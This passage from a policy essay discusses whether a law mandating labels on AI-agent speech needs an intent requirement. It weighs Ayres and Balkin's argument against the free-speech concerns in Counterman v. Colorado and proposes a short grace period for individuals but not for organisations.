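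Free speech groups would object most to the lack of an intent requirement, because such a requirement protects speakers who make honest mistakes. Ayres and Balkin cite *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), in which the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that a person who made online threats had some understanding that the messages were threatening. The Court feared that people would otherwise censor themselves. Ayres and Balkin reply that this reasoning does not apply to AI programs, which have no liberty to protect and are not afraid to speak. But the person who runs an agent would pay the fine, and that could make them afraid to speak.

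A law could reduce this risk by giving individuals a few days to add a missing label before any penalty applies. The grace period should not cover organisations, because one running a campaign of only 30 days could label nothing until someone complained.
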